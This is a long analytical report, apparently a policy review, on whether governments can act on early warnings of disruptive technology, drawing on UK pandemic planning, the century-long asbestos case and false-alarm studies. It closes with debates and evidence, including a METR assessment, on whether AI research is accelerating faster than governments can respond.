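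Officials had expected the influenza plan to work for other respiratory diseases too, an idea they summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". The planners, writing in 2011, assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading, so they planned for 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks while encouraging healthy people to carry on as normal. Ministers virtually abandoned the plan when Covid-19 arrived. They then had no system for testing people, tracing their contacts and isolating the infected that could grow to the size of a pandemic. A separate health service programme for rare and dangerous infections did these things routinely, but planners had never connected it to the influenza plan.

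Accounts of what went wrong differ. Mengesha and colleagues stress that the planners did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread the infection. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hallett's history of pandemics records widespread infection without symptoms in past influenza pandemics too. Matt Hancock, who was health secretary when the pandemic began, told the inquiry that planning for the wrong virus was a much smaller error than planning to deal with a disaster instead of preventing it.

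Several senior officials drew lessons that support the case for general capacity. Christopher Wormald, the top civil servant in the health department, said it had relied too much on plans and now thought in terms of flexible capabilities it could combine to suit the disease. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, said that no country could keep a specific response ready for every eventuality, but that some capabilities are useful in most of them.

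The case also supports the opposite view. SARS and a later coronavirus, MERS, had already caused deadly outbreaks, and Hallett finds that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat, told the inquiry that it lacked the capacity to plan for many pandemic scenarios. A willing government could have corrected this failure of planning, as the strong claim about unpreparedness requires. The 2011 plan was also meant to be general. It called for flexible and adaptable plans, but this guidance did not provide laboratories or contact tracers.

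Britain was also short of general capacity. Hallett reports that health and social care services were running close to their limits before the pandemic, and that widespread heart disease, diabetes and obesity made the population more vulnerable. One country's history cannot show how much each weakness mattered. Studies comparing preparedness scores with COVID-19 deaths across many countries are a broader test.

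### AI as normal technology

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a similar argument about AI in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that AI affects the economy slowly because companies have to build products around it, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. If they are right, a labour ministry would have time to observe the effects and adjust. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they note that the writer Derek Thompson disagrees with them about safety but accepts this part of their argument, partly because economic growth had so far been average and US unemployment was below 5%.

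Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow adoption gives no protection against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing harm. Their answer to misuse is a separate argument for resilience. They argue that keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands depends on a single point of control, which could fail if one technical advance made models cheaper to train. Like Toner, they expect such controls to become steadily more invasive, since AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. They estimate that openly available models are a few months behind the best ones.

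Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent for resilience, which spreads defences across society, is software security. Free automated tools have for years been able to find software flaws on a scale no human could match, but attackers did not gain a permanent advantage, because defenders used the same tools, had better access to the systems being tested, and paid outsiders to report flaws. They admit that the early years of internet attacks were painful, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. For biological attacks, they suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, because even with instructions from an AI model, an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

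The software precedent is most convincing for large technology companies, which have the staff to use new tools quickly. Schools, hospitals and power grids are less well defended, and a few months may not be long enough for them to catch up. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want governments to invest in defence now. They also accept that testing models before release can give defenders more time, and that resilience requires early warning systems. Critics who expect very fast AI progress doubt that the delays Kapoor and Narayanan rely on will last.

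### Leaving it to general law

Some lawyers go further and ask legislators to do less. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general rules on negligence, contract, fraud and crime work better for new technologies than statutes written for each one. Fraud law still applies when a chatbot writes the message, and judges can extend old principles to new facts case by case. Dickinson sees a recurring pattern, from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people admire an invention, then fear it, then pass laws that remain after the fear has faded.

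Dickinson gives several reasons why such laws turn out badly. Legislators cannot gather enough detailed knowledge of a fast-moving industry, so they have to guess where it is going. Large companies have more to gain than ordinary citizens from shaping the rules, and they are better organised. Revising a rule may then be so slow and legally risky that regulators leave it in place after the technology has changed. One of Dickinson's case studies is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Chesterman also criticises.

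This argument is good for harms that are common, moderate and easy to trace to somebody, but less persuasive for rare disasters. Courts usually act after someone has suffered harm and sued, and a company that causes a catastrophe may not be able to pay for it. Old rules can also contain hidden assumptions, like the maritime definition of a ship as a "manned" vessel, which a court may not be willing to interpret broadly.

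Dickinson and Parson both start from the premise that regulators know too little, but they reach nearly opposite conclusions. Dickinson wants new laws to be rare and general, while Parson wants expert agencies to have more power to intervene early. "General capacity" therefore covers more than one programme, so evidence for public health laboratories, for example, does not support leaving AI to the courts.

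### How far the two views differ

A government with general capacity still needs to know when to use it. Excellent laboratories cannot be used against a disease until the government learns that it is spreading and somebody decides that the news is serious enough to act on. Mengesha and colleagues say that their method identifies what a government should have but not when to invest in it. They want officials to revisit the grid whenever monitored conditions pass a threshold agreed in advance.

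Such a trigger can be set without forecasting when it will be met. Some AI developers have adopted "if-then commitments", promising to take a particular safety measure if a model shows a particular dangerous capability. These commitments depend on someone running the test and reporting the result honestly. Mengesha and colleagues note that developers set different thresholds and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one.

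Many policies combine the two views. The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* lists better foresight and more adaptable regulation among its five elements. Toner, whose adaptation buffer depends on warning, recommends several of the same defences as Kapoor and Narayanan. The two sides disagree mainly about how far to tailor preparations to a particular forecast.

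A simple calculation shows what that depends on. Suppose that an agency with no preparation needs 12 months to carry out a response. A plan tailored to one threat reduces this to 4 months if that threat arrives, but is no help with any other. For the same money, general capacity would reduce it to 6 months for every threat. If the forecast is right with probability *p*, the tailored plan takes on average

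4*p* + 12(1 − *p*) = 12 − 8*p* months.

This is less than 6 only if *p* is above 75%. The months are invented, but Hallett's table of past outbreaks gives a rough idea of *p* for influenza. Of the seven respiratory pandemics it lists since 1889, five were influenza and one more may have been. That makes *p* either 71%, just below the threshold, or 86%, above it. Preparing mainly for influenza was reasonable, and the worse mistake may have been keeping so little in reserve in case that approach failed.

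For AI, *p* depends on the kind of warning. It is probably low for a prediction made years ahead about how people will misuse a technology that does not exist yet, and in such cases the advocates of general capacity have the better argument. But if a test shows that one company's model can already find serious flaws in widely used software, it is fairly safe to predict that other models will soon be able to do the same. A government that ignored such a warning because forecasts are unreliable would be misapplying Collingridge's argument, which is about effects that nobody can yet observe.

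## The case that interests and authority matter more than information

Governments also ignore warnings they have no good reason to doubt. On the political view of governance disruption, this happens more often than surprise. Somebody usually knew what was coming, but the information never reached anyone with influence, or the people who could act stood to lose by acting, or nobody had the legal authority to act.

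Officials who miss a development because they never talk to researchers have still failed to prepare, whereas failures caused by conflicting interests count against the strong claim. When an agency lacks a power, the legislature may have overlooked the gap, which is also a failure of preparation, or it may have refused to grant the power, which counts against the claim.

### Public information that officials missed

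In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that shocked US policymakers, who had assumed China could not produce globally competitive AI at scale. Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, point out that most AI researchers were not shocked. Chinese academic papers, patents and commercial activity had shown the progress as it happened. In the Hoover Institution's *China's AI Breakthrough*, one speaker recalls a California meeting where several China specialists admitted they were surprised, while people from American AI companies said they had been tracking DeepSeek for some time.

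Riekhof and Lin blame the surprise over DeepSeek partly on how seldom officials talked to researchers and partly on a failure of imagination. US export controls had cut China off from the most advanced chips, and outside observers assumed that better AI needed better hardware. DeepSeek's engineers instead tailored their software to the chips they had. Programmers had known this technique for decades but had mostly stopped using it as computing power got cheaper.

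This case supports the political view less than it appears to, because perhaps nobody had turned the papers and patents into a message telling an official what to expect and when. In *How to warn*, Meyer and Otto (2016) argue that researchers should distinguish such evidence from actual warnings. Whittlestone and Clark propose the obvious remedy, a monitoring office with close links to policymakers.

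The attacks of 11 September 2001 fit the political view somewhat better. Riekhof and Lin note that legal as well as cultural barriers kept US intelligence agencies and domestic law enforcement from sharing information in time. Collecting more information would not have removed those barriers.

### Asbestos from 1898 to 1999

The European Environment Agency, a European Union body, has published two large collections of cases in which people gave early warning of a hazard. Harremoës, Gee and colleagues edited the first, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), and a second followed in 2013. Asbestos, one of the best documented cases, is mainly an example of harm, since it made no law obsolete, but it also shows an agency failing for decades to do its job of keeping factories safe.

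*Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg, begins with an 1898 report by Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, that asbestos dust was injuring workers and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. Her reports and similar ones from 1909 and 1910 circulated widely among politicians, who "simply ignored" them. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government inquiry about a patient who had worked in an asbestos factory. The man said that ten people had been working in his room when he started and he was the only one still alive. Nobody checked this. Murray added that factories now took more trouble over dust, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. Also in 1906, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among textile workers, with little effect.

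Britain's Factory Department looked at the dangers of asbestos again in the 1910s and found too little evidence for further action. It commissioned a proper survey at the end of the 1920s, after several doctors had published cases. The survey found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of workers with 20 years or more in the industry. The government introduced dust controls, medical checks and compensation in 1931.

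These rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process, so they did not protect the insulation workers and other users who faced the greatest danger. The authorities brought two prosecutions under them in the next 37 years. Meanwhile, evidence of the danger grew. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found ten times the expected rate of lung cancer among long-serving workers at a factory owned by Turner Brothers, whose directors had tried to suppress the result. In 1960 researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that a few months of exposure could cause, and by 1964 most experts accepted the link.

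New British rules in 1969 still took no account of cancer. Britain tightened the limits and introduced a licensing scheme in the 1980s, then banned all asbestos in 1999, 101 years after Deane's report. A Dutch study that Gee and Greenberg cite estimated that a ban in the Netherlands in 1965, instead of 1993, would have spared about 34,000 victims.

Part of the delay was innocent, because asbestos diseases appear 10 to 40 years after exposure and factories were gradually getting less dusty. Officials could always say that the sick had been exposed when factories were dustier and that present conditions were probably safe, and nobody could disprove this for another 20 years. But this excuse was much weaker after 1964, and it does not explain why inspectors so rarely enforced existing rules.

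### Who pays for acting

Gee and Greenberg put much of the blame on economics. Asbestos was profitable for employers and provided jobs for workers, while most of the cost of disease fell on the sick, their families, the health service and insurers. Politicians found it hard to impose immediate costs on powerful groups for the sake of benefits decades away.

A little algebra shows why more information may not help in such cases. Let *p* be the probability that a warning is right, *H* the harm that prevention would avoid and *C* the cost of prevention. Society gains on average by acting if

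*pH* > *C*.

A decision-maker who bears only a share *a* of the harm and a share *b* of the cost gains by acting if

*paH* > *bC*.

Suppose a harm would cost £100 million and preventing it would cost £10 million. Society should act once the probability of harm passes 10%. A manufacturer that would pay for all of the prevention but only 5% of the harm would spend £10 million to save at most £5 million, so it would lose by acting even if the warning were certain to be right. If the law made it pay for half of the harm, it would gain by acting once the probability passed 20%.

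Insurers provide some evidence that interests and authority matter more than information. By 1918 companies in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers, about a year after Britain's Factory Department had again judged the evidence insufficient. Knowledge of the hazard was much the same on both sides of the Atlantic, but the insurers would have had to pay for the deaths. They could also act simply by turning customers away, whereas the Factory Department would have had to regulate an industry.

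The agency's second collection puts more emphasis on deliberate resistance. According to PreventionWeb, it found that some companies hid or ignored evidence of risk to protect short-term profits, and that some scientists played down risks under pressure from vested interests. But in five of its cases, authorities responded quickly and the public benefited, so these interests do not always prevent a quick response.

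### How common false alarms are

An official who acted on every warning would impose many pointless rules. To find out how often this happens, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the suspected risk did not exist.

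Four of the 88 cases met this test. About a third of the total were real risks, such as acid rain, and in another third the science was still unsettled. Most of the others were alarms that regulators had never acted on, such as the supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, or cases in which the critics had considered only one of several risks.

One of the four was the American response to swine flu in 1976. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died, apparently from a relative of the virus behind the 1918 pandemic. President Ford committed $135 million to vaccinating the whole population. About 40 million people received the vaccine, the epidemic never came, and the programme caused some deaths. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, but some others thought distributing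 it would then take too long.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their figures do show that critics have exaggerated the number of needless rules, but four in 88 is not the proportion of warnings that are false, because their definition leaves out every false warning that officials rightly ignored, and these may be numerous. False alarms can also be hard to identify, as Maynard argued in *Late lessons from early warnings*, a review of the agency's first collection, whose editors had looked for false alarms and found no good examples. If a regulator rejects a drug because of a worrying laboratory result, nobody will ever find out whether the drug would have hurt anyone.

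### Why officials discount warnings

Political scientists who study wars and mass atrocities call the failure to act on advance notice the "warning-response gap". According to Meyer and Otto, the literature has put too much weight on political will and has treated the warning itself as unproblematic. Research into cases from Rwanda in 1994 to Crimea in 2014, discussed in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (Meyer 2020), found that scholars tend to overestimate how many warnings leaders received and underestimate how hard it is to give a persuasive one.

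Senior officials hear far more warnings than experts come across in their own work, and the warnings usually come with a request for money, so officials learn to ask what the person warning them has to gain. Meyer cites a New York Times investigation which suggested that some in the US government discounted early warnings about the coronavirus because they suspected political bias against China. Many warnings are also vague. Several British scientists later wondered whether they should have said sooner and more bluntly how many people might die.

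Past false alarms make officials even more doubtful. In 2009 critics accused the British government of overreacting to a swine flu pandemic that proved much milder than expected. Meyer suggests that this memory was one reason senior officials in Europe underestimated the coronavirus in 2020. They had also based their plans on influenza, while leaders in many Asian countries had more dangerous viruses in mind.

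Some of this discounting is reasonable. In the example above, society gains by acting once *p* passes 10%. If a run of false alarms lowers an official's estimate of *p* from 30% to 8%, the official will wait even if they care only about the public. Inaction after a warning is therefore weak evidence of bad motives.

Meyer found that people whose warnings succeed tend to have a good record, know the decision-makers personally and share their political outlook. Listening to someone because of personal ties or shared politics is much harder to defend than listening because of their record, since neither makes a forecast more accurate. Meyer also accepts that warnings may sometimes fail mainly because leaders cannot bear unwelcome advice.

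### Crisis, power and the word "we"

Chesterman takes the political view further in the review of Maas's book, arguing that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency came after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The taboo on chemical weapons owes much to the gas attacks of 1914–18. Chesterman acknowledges that governments can sometimes move quickly, as in the agreement to protect the ozone layer, but they still find it difficult to act on climate change despite a fairly clear scientific consensus.

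Climate change is the best of these examples for the political view, because ignorance is such a poor explanation. The other examples are less conclusive. Starting from famous institutions and looking back for a crisis leaves out the crises that produced no institution. The argument is also about major changes to the world order, and much of governance is more modest. The IMO's code for crewless ships, for instance, came out of years of committee work without a disaster to prompt it.

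Chesterman also objects that Maas's book obscures who is supposed to act. It uses the word "we" more than 400 times, often in statements about what "we" should do about AI, which he says hides the differences between states, international bodies and companies. Governments control access to markets and can restrict chip exports, but a few private firms decide what frontier models to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release them. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, discusses this concentration of corporate power at greater length. An earlier essay in Just Security, *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, adds that most states are wary of strict rules for fear that innovation will move elsewhere. In an extract in The Living Library, the essay concludes that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, and vice versa.

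If that is right, a warning about AI may reach many governments that would like to act but have no power over the developers, and a few that have the power but would rather not use it. Governments' priorities can also change without new evidence. In 2023 a summit at Bletchley Park in England led several governments to set up AI safety institutes. By 2025 Britain and the United States had renamed theirs, and that year's summit had replaced "safety" in its title with "action". A lack of information probably doesn't explain this change, since these governments had just created bodies to supply it.

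### When a warning changes interests

The political view is weakest where it treats interests as fixed. British asbestos policy in the 1980s shows how they can change. Television programmes in the 1970s and a complaint from a member of Parliament had led the government to appoint a committee of inquiry, which reported in 1979. It recommended banning the most notorious type of asbestos, licensing asbestos-removal contractors and lowering the dust limits. In 1982 a documentary followed Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old with mesothelioma who had worked at an asbestos plant for only a few months. The government responded by carrying out the committee's recommendations.

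The film added little to scientific knowledge, and Doll was among those who criticised it as unscientific and emotional. But it made delay politically harder for ministers. This supports the political view on timing, though ministers could respond as they did only because the committee had already written a plan. Riekhof and Lin also recommend drafting and rehearsing responses before a surprise happens. Even if major change needs a crisis, earlier warnings can still determine which proposals are ready when one comes.

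Legal liability can also change interests. Johns Manville, the world's largest asbestos company, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, while still profitable, to deal with claims against it. In 1994 Turner Brothers arranged to pay up to £1 billion. A former Johns Manville director later argued that medical research, insistent warnings and a rigorous dust-reduction programme would have saved lives and probably the shareholders too. If so, prevention was in the company's long-term interest. A manager who expects to retire before the claims arrive may still ignore that interest, so liability works best when victims can sue soon after the harm.

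People who give warnings can appeal to officials' existing interests. Meyer describes a successful warning about a foreign conflict. It stressed that the violence would trouble important groups of voters, such as evangelical Christians, and that leaders might lose votes.

Chesterman records a possible recent case in AI. By mid-2026, fears about cyberattacks after Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview had led the Trump administration to provide for a voluntary scheme of government scrutiny of frontier models before release. The administration had previously shown little enthusiasm for such checks, and it acted before any catastrophe.

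### Telling "no warning" from "warning ignored"

After a failure, leaders have a motive to say that nobody warned them, and experts have a motive to claim that they gave warning. Riekhof and Lin complain that official reviews focus on failures of warning, which lets policymakers escape blame for their own inaction. They want reviewers to examine why leaders did not heed the warnings and why nobody made contingency plans.

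| Explanation | Evidence in the files |
|---|---|
| No usable warning | No dated message was specific enough to act on |
| Nobody with influence absorbed it | A specific message reached only researchers or junior staff |
| Interests | Someone with authority understood the message, had time to act and declined because of who would bear the cost |
| No authority | Officials tried to act, but the law gave them no power to do so |

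Files are often incomplete, particularly if a company or ministry has something to hide. Gee and Greenberg note that compensation trials have frequently exposed contradictions between what asbestos companies said and what they did. Researchers can also compare cases where only the information changed with cases where only the interests changed.

Asbestos allows both comparisons. The British government acted about a year after its 1930 survey, which suggests that a lack of solid evidence had held it back until then. It could have gathered that evidence much earlier by following up Deane's report, so these first three decades fit the claim about unpreparedness fairly well. The later decades do not fit it, because Britain was slow to act even when it had the evidence. Germany made lung cancer from asbestos a compensable disease in 1943, while Britain took until about 1985, three decades after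 Doll's study, and even then required the victim to have asbestosis as well. By then British officials had at least as much evidence as the Germans had needed.

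## The case that AI moves too fast for warning to help

A government may understand a warning, want to act on it and have the authority to do so, but still be too slow. According to the fourth view of governance disruption, AI now advances so quickly that lead time is shorter than the fastest response any government could achieve. If so, better monitoring would mostly help officials learn sooner about things they could not stop.

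People who hold this view may be overestimating how quickly AI is advancing, or governments may be able to respond much faster than they have in the past.

### A century of progress in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue for expecting this kind of speed. They say human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the useful thinking that AI systems contribute to research could grow much faster. When they wrote, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would let developers run 25 times as many equally able "AI researchers" each year as the year before.

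Growth in AI research effort matters little while AI does only a small part of the world's research. But suppose AI systems contribute as much as all human researchers, with each group supplying one unit of effort. A year later, humans supply 1.04 units and AI systems supply 25, so the total has risen from 2 units to about 26.

Progress grows more slowly than research effort because researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first and people who work in parallel get in each other's way. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both effects and calculate that fitting a century of progress at the recent rate into a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold, or nearly double every year. In their conservative scenario, developers can no longer scale up training runs and AI does not speed up its own improvement, but research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold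 over the decade.

The weakest part of the argument is probably its treatment of experiments. If an important project has to wait for a drug trial or a new factory, extra thinking adds little. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* deals with this by raising the required increase in effort to 10,000-fold, which its conservative scenario easily exceeds, but the adjustment is assumed rather than derived from data. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that the average rate of progress could be high even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, because mathematics, computer science and some kinds of biology depend less on physical work. This is a fair reply about the average, but it offers little reassurance about governance, since tools for attacking software could improve at the fast rate and vaccines at the slow one.

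That decade would begin only when AI could do almost all the intellectual work of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is likely within two decades and could be only years away.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test a bomb about 200 days later. Astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if he and the others had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a very different and much riskier course.

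The trouble comes from technology speeding up while people do not. If people had sped up as well, only the dates of events would be different. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer another version of the thought experiment, in which technology advances at its historical rate but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

### What speed does to response time

The invented agency from the beginning of this report needed 2 months to verify a warning, 3 to decide and 12 to implement. Suppose AI tools halve the time needed for verification and implementation, but ministers still need 3 months to consult and decide. Response time falls from 17 months to 10. A 12-month lead, which previously left only 7 months for implementation, is now sufficient. A 6-month lead is still too short, because it leaves 2 months for implementation that takes 6.

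The same AI may also shorten the lead. Let *L* be the lead the agency would have had at the old pace, and let AI speed up the technology, verification and implementation by the same factor *s*. The agency finishes in time if

*L*/*s* ≥ (*V* + *I*)/*s* + *D*,

which is the same as

*L* ≥ *V* + *I* + *sD*.

At the old pace, the agency needed a lead of 17 months. When *s* is 2, it needs a lead equal to 20 months of progress at the old pace, and when *s* is 4, it needs 26. The agency falls behind even though it uses AI just as well as the developers do, because developers now make as much progress during its 3 months of deliberation as they once made in 6 or 12. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly write that accelerating technology is like slowing down whatever does not accelerate with it.

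Legislation may not accelerate. An AI system can draft a bill in minutes, but hearings, votes and court challenges give people time to object. Some delays are required by law. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead. Its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the companies announced their trial results, possibly for this reason. A legislature could shorten such notice periods, but critics would then have less time to prepare.

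Consent is harder to speed up. If members of a parliament approved a bill that none of them had had time to understand, their consent would be largely a formality. Treaties need the agreement of many governments, each with its own opponents to persuade.

Physical work sets other limits. Builders have to pour foundations and wait for equipment, so a laboratory that a government needs in a crisis may take years to complete. In clinical trials, AI might help researchers choose a better vaccine or find volunteers sooner, but they would still have to wait six months to see a side effect that takes that long to appear. Asbestos is an extreme case, with diseases that developed 10 to 40 years after exposure.

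The example changes a good deal if implementation includes work of this kind. In the third row below, 8 of the original 12 months are trials or construction that AI cannot shorten. The last two rows use the earlier assumption that an agency with staff and draft orders in place can implement its decision in 4 months.

| Situation | Verify | Decide | Implement | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
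| Unprepared, without AI | 2 | 3 | 12 | 17 |
| Unprepared, with AI | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Unprepared, with AI, but 8 months cannot be shortened | 1 | 3 | 10 | 14 |
| Prepared, without AI | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Prepared, with AI | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

With both preparation and AI, a lead of 6 months is exactly enough, so a short lead time would not necessarily make every response hopeless. But the agency would have to do much of the work before any specific warning arrived, when it would know least about what to prepare for. If the lead were shorter than the 3 months it takes to decide, even this would fail, unless the legislature had agreed in advance what officials could do.

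### Decisions that cannot wait for better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that governments could leave some of the hardest problems to later AI systems, since the same progress that hurries governments also makes AI more capable. They do not accept this for every problem.

Some dangers may arrive before any AI system is both capable enough to help and safe to rely on. Some opportunities may also disappear. Governments might agree to share power while none of them knows who will be ahead, but a government that already had the lead would have little reason to sign. The same applies to sharing resources in space. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that one country or company could turn a temporary technological lead into a permanent advantage by claiming those resources first.

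Early rules can also be hard to change. The internet still reflects early decisions about its protocols and websites' legal liability, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the first laws on AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf) to have similarly lasting effects. Slow institutions take time to reform, so a government that wants a faster procurement office or a better-informed legislature during a crisis has to start reforming them before the crisis. Even the ability to use advanced AI later depends on choices made now about who will have access to it.

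These are reasons to prepare early, as MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude, so their work supports only part of the pessimistic view. They think human institutions will struggle to keep up, but they also recommend practical steps, such as building AI tools for public decision-making and removing rules that make these tools needlessly difficult for officials to use.

One objection to acting early is that the decisions may be bad, and a mistaken precedent would last as long as a good one. Collingridge's warning about technologies whose effects nobody can yet observe applies strongly to the ownership of asteroids or the rights of digital minds. The argument for acting early is more convincing for steps that would be useful in many futures, such as informing legislatures faster, than for detailed rules about conditions nobody has seen yet.

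### Is AI progress already speeding up?

The best recent evidence comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. From August to October 2026, its staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In extracts quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR said it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

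The main measurement, a score that combines many tests, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Training computation had not grown faster than before, so METR looked for another cause and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times as it received more data.

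Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these answers very little weight, because employees had put little effort into them and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

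Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. The second reason is plausible, and it is a problem for anyone who hopes to rely on public warnings, because the evidence that would persuade people that progress is fast may become more dangerous to publish as progress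 speeds up.

METR's work also shows how long verification can take. It published its findings 85 days after its staff began, even though Anthropic cooperated and provided two of its best-informed researchers. At the doubled pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it previously made in five to six months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but says those models had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold. If so, almost four months passed before an outside evaluator told the public. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR wrote that the August report "overall understates" the acceleration.

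The evidence about Google is much weaker. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI models to build the next generation of AI. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Neither the remark nor the releases measure a speed-up. Kilpatrick may have meant only that AI assists Google's researchers, which is far from a model building its successor without human involvement. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster.

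It is also unclear how much faster AI progresses when companies write more code. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with him. Even if his estimate of researchers' output is right, it could be a misleading guide to progress, since a company whose researchers are waiting for computing power to run experiments may write far more code without improving its models any faster.

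AI progress had also accelerated earlier. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast from about April 2024 as in the two years before. In a separate analysis, it found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, apparently because developers had begun to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A change in technique can therefore speed up progress without AI doing the research. The earlier acceleration also means that METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with a period that was already fast by Epoch AI's measure.

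This evidence makes some acceleration likely, at least at Anthropic. But the acceleration is well below the tenfold rate in the thought experiment, and it is in test scores, which may rise faster than the abilities that cause disruption.

### How long before others catch up

For dangers that come from misuse, lead time depends on how fast other developers reach the same capability, so a faster leader does not automatically shorten it. Suppose the best open-weight model is 12 months of progress behind the best private one. If only the leading company doubles its pace, the open-weight developer still needs 12 months to reach today's frontier. If the open-weight developer doubles its pace too, it needs 6 months. At the 1.4-fold speed-up that METR found when it included all developers, the open-weight developer would need between 8 and 9 months.

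Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker. Since Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, the gap with China also gives a rough idea of how far open-weight models lag. Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate of a few months is shorter, and both estimates are informed judgements.

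Researchers can measure how far open-weight models lag behind private ones by taking many test scores that private models reached first and averaging the time until an open-weight model matched each one. The lag will look too short if open-weight developers tune their models to the tests. It also depends on the starting date, because companies use new models internally before they release them. An official who learns of a capability when the company first detects it has more time to prepare than one who reads about it on the day of release.

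The hypothetical agency's 10-month response falls within Amodei's range of 6 to 12 months. The agency would finish with a 12-month lead but would complete only a third of the implementation with a 6-month lead. This margin is poor, but it does not support the claim that every feasible response would be too slow.

### Slow adoption and faster government

The main reply from those who regard AI as a normal technology is that adoption is slow. Slow adoption gives governments more time to deal with AI's effects on employment and most of the economy, but not with its misuse.

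AI could also help governments decide faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI systems could forecast events, check arguments and anticipate the effects of policies. They also imagine AI negotiators that exchange secret information, reach an agreement and then erase the information, which might let rival countries find a bargain that neither could safely propose. If such tools gave ministers a clear view of their options within days, decisions might take less than the 3 months allowed for them.

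But MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that rapid and complicated change could make it harder for officials to judge between conflicting advice, even if much of it is accurate. Governments may also have worse tools than the companies they oversee. The AI forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, notes that developers have stronger models than the public can use and apply vastly more computing power to their own work. An agency using a weaker model would gain less from AI than the algebra above assumes. Even if AI wrote a software repair in minutes, operators would still have to install it.

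### Slowing the technology down

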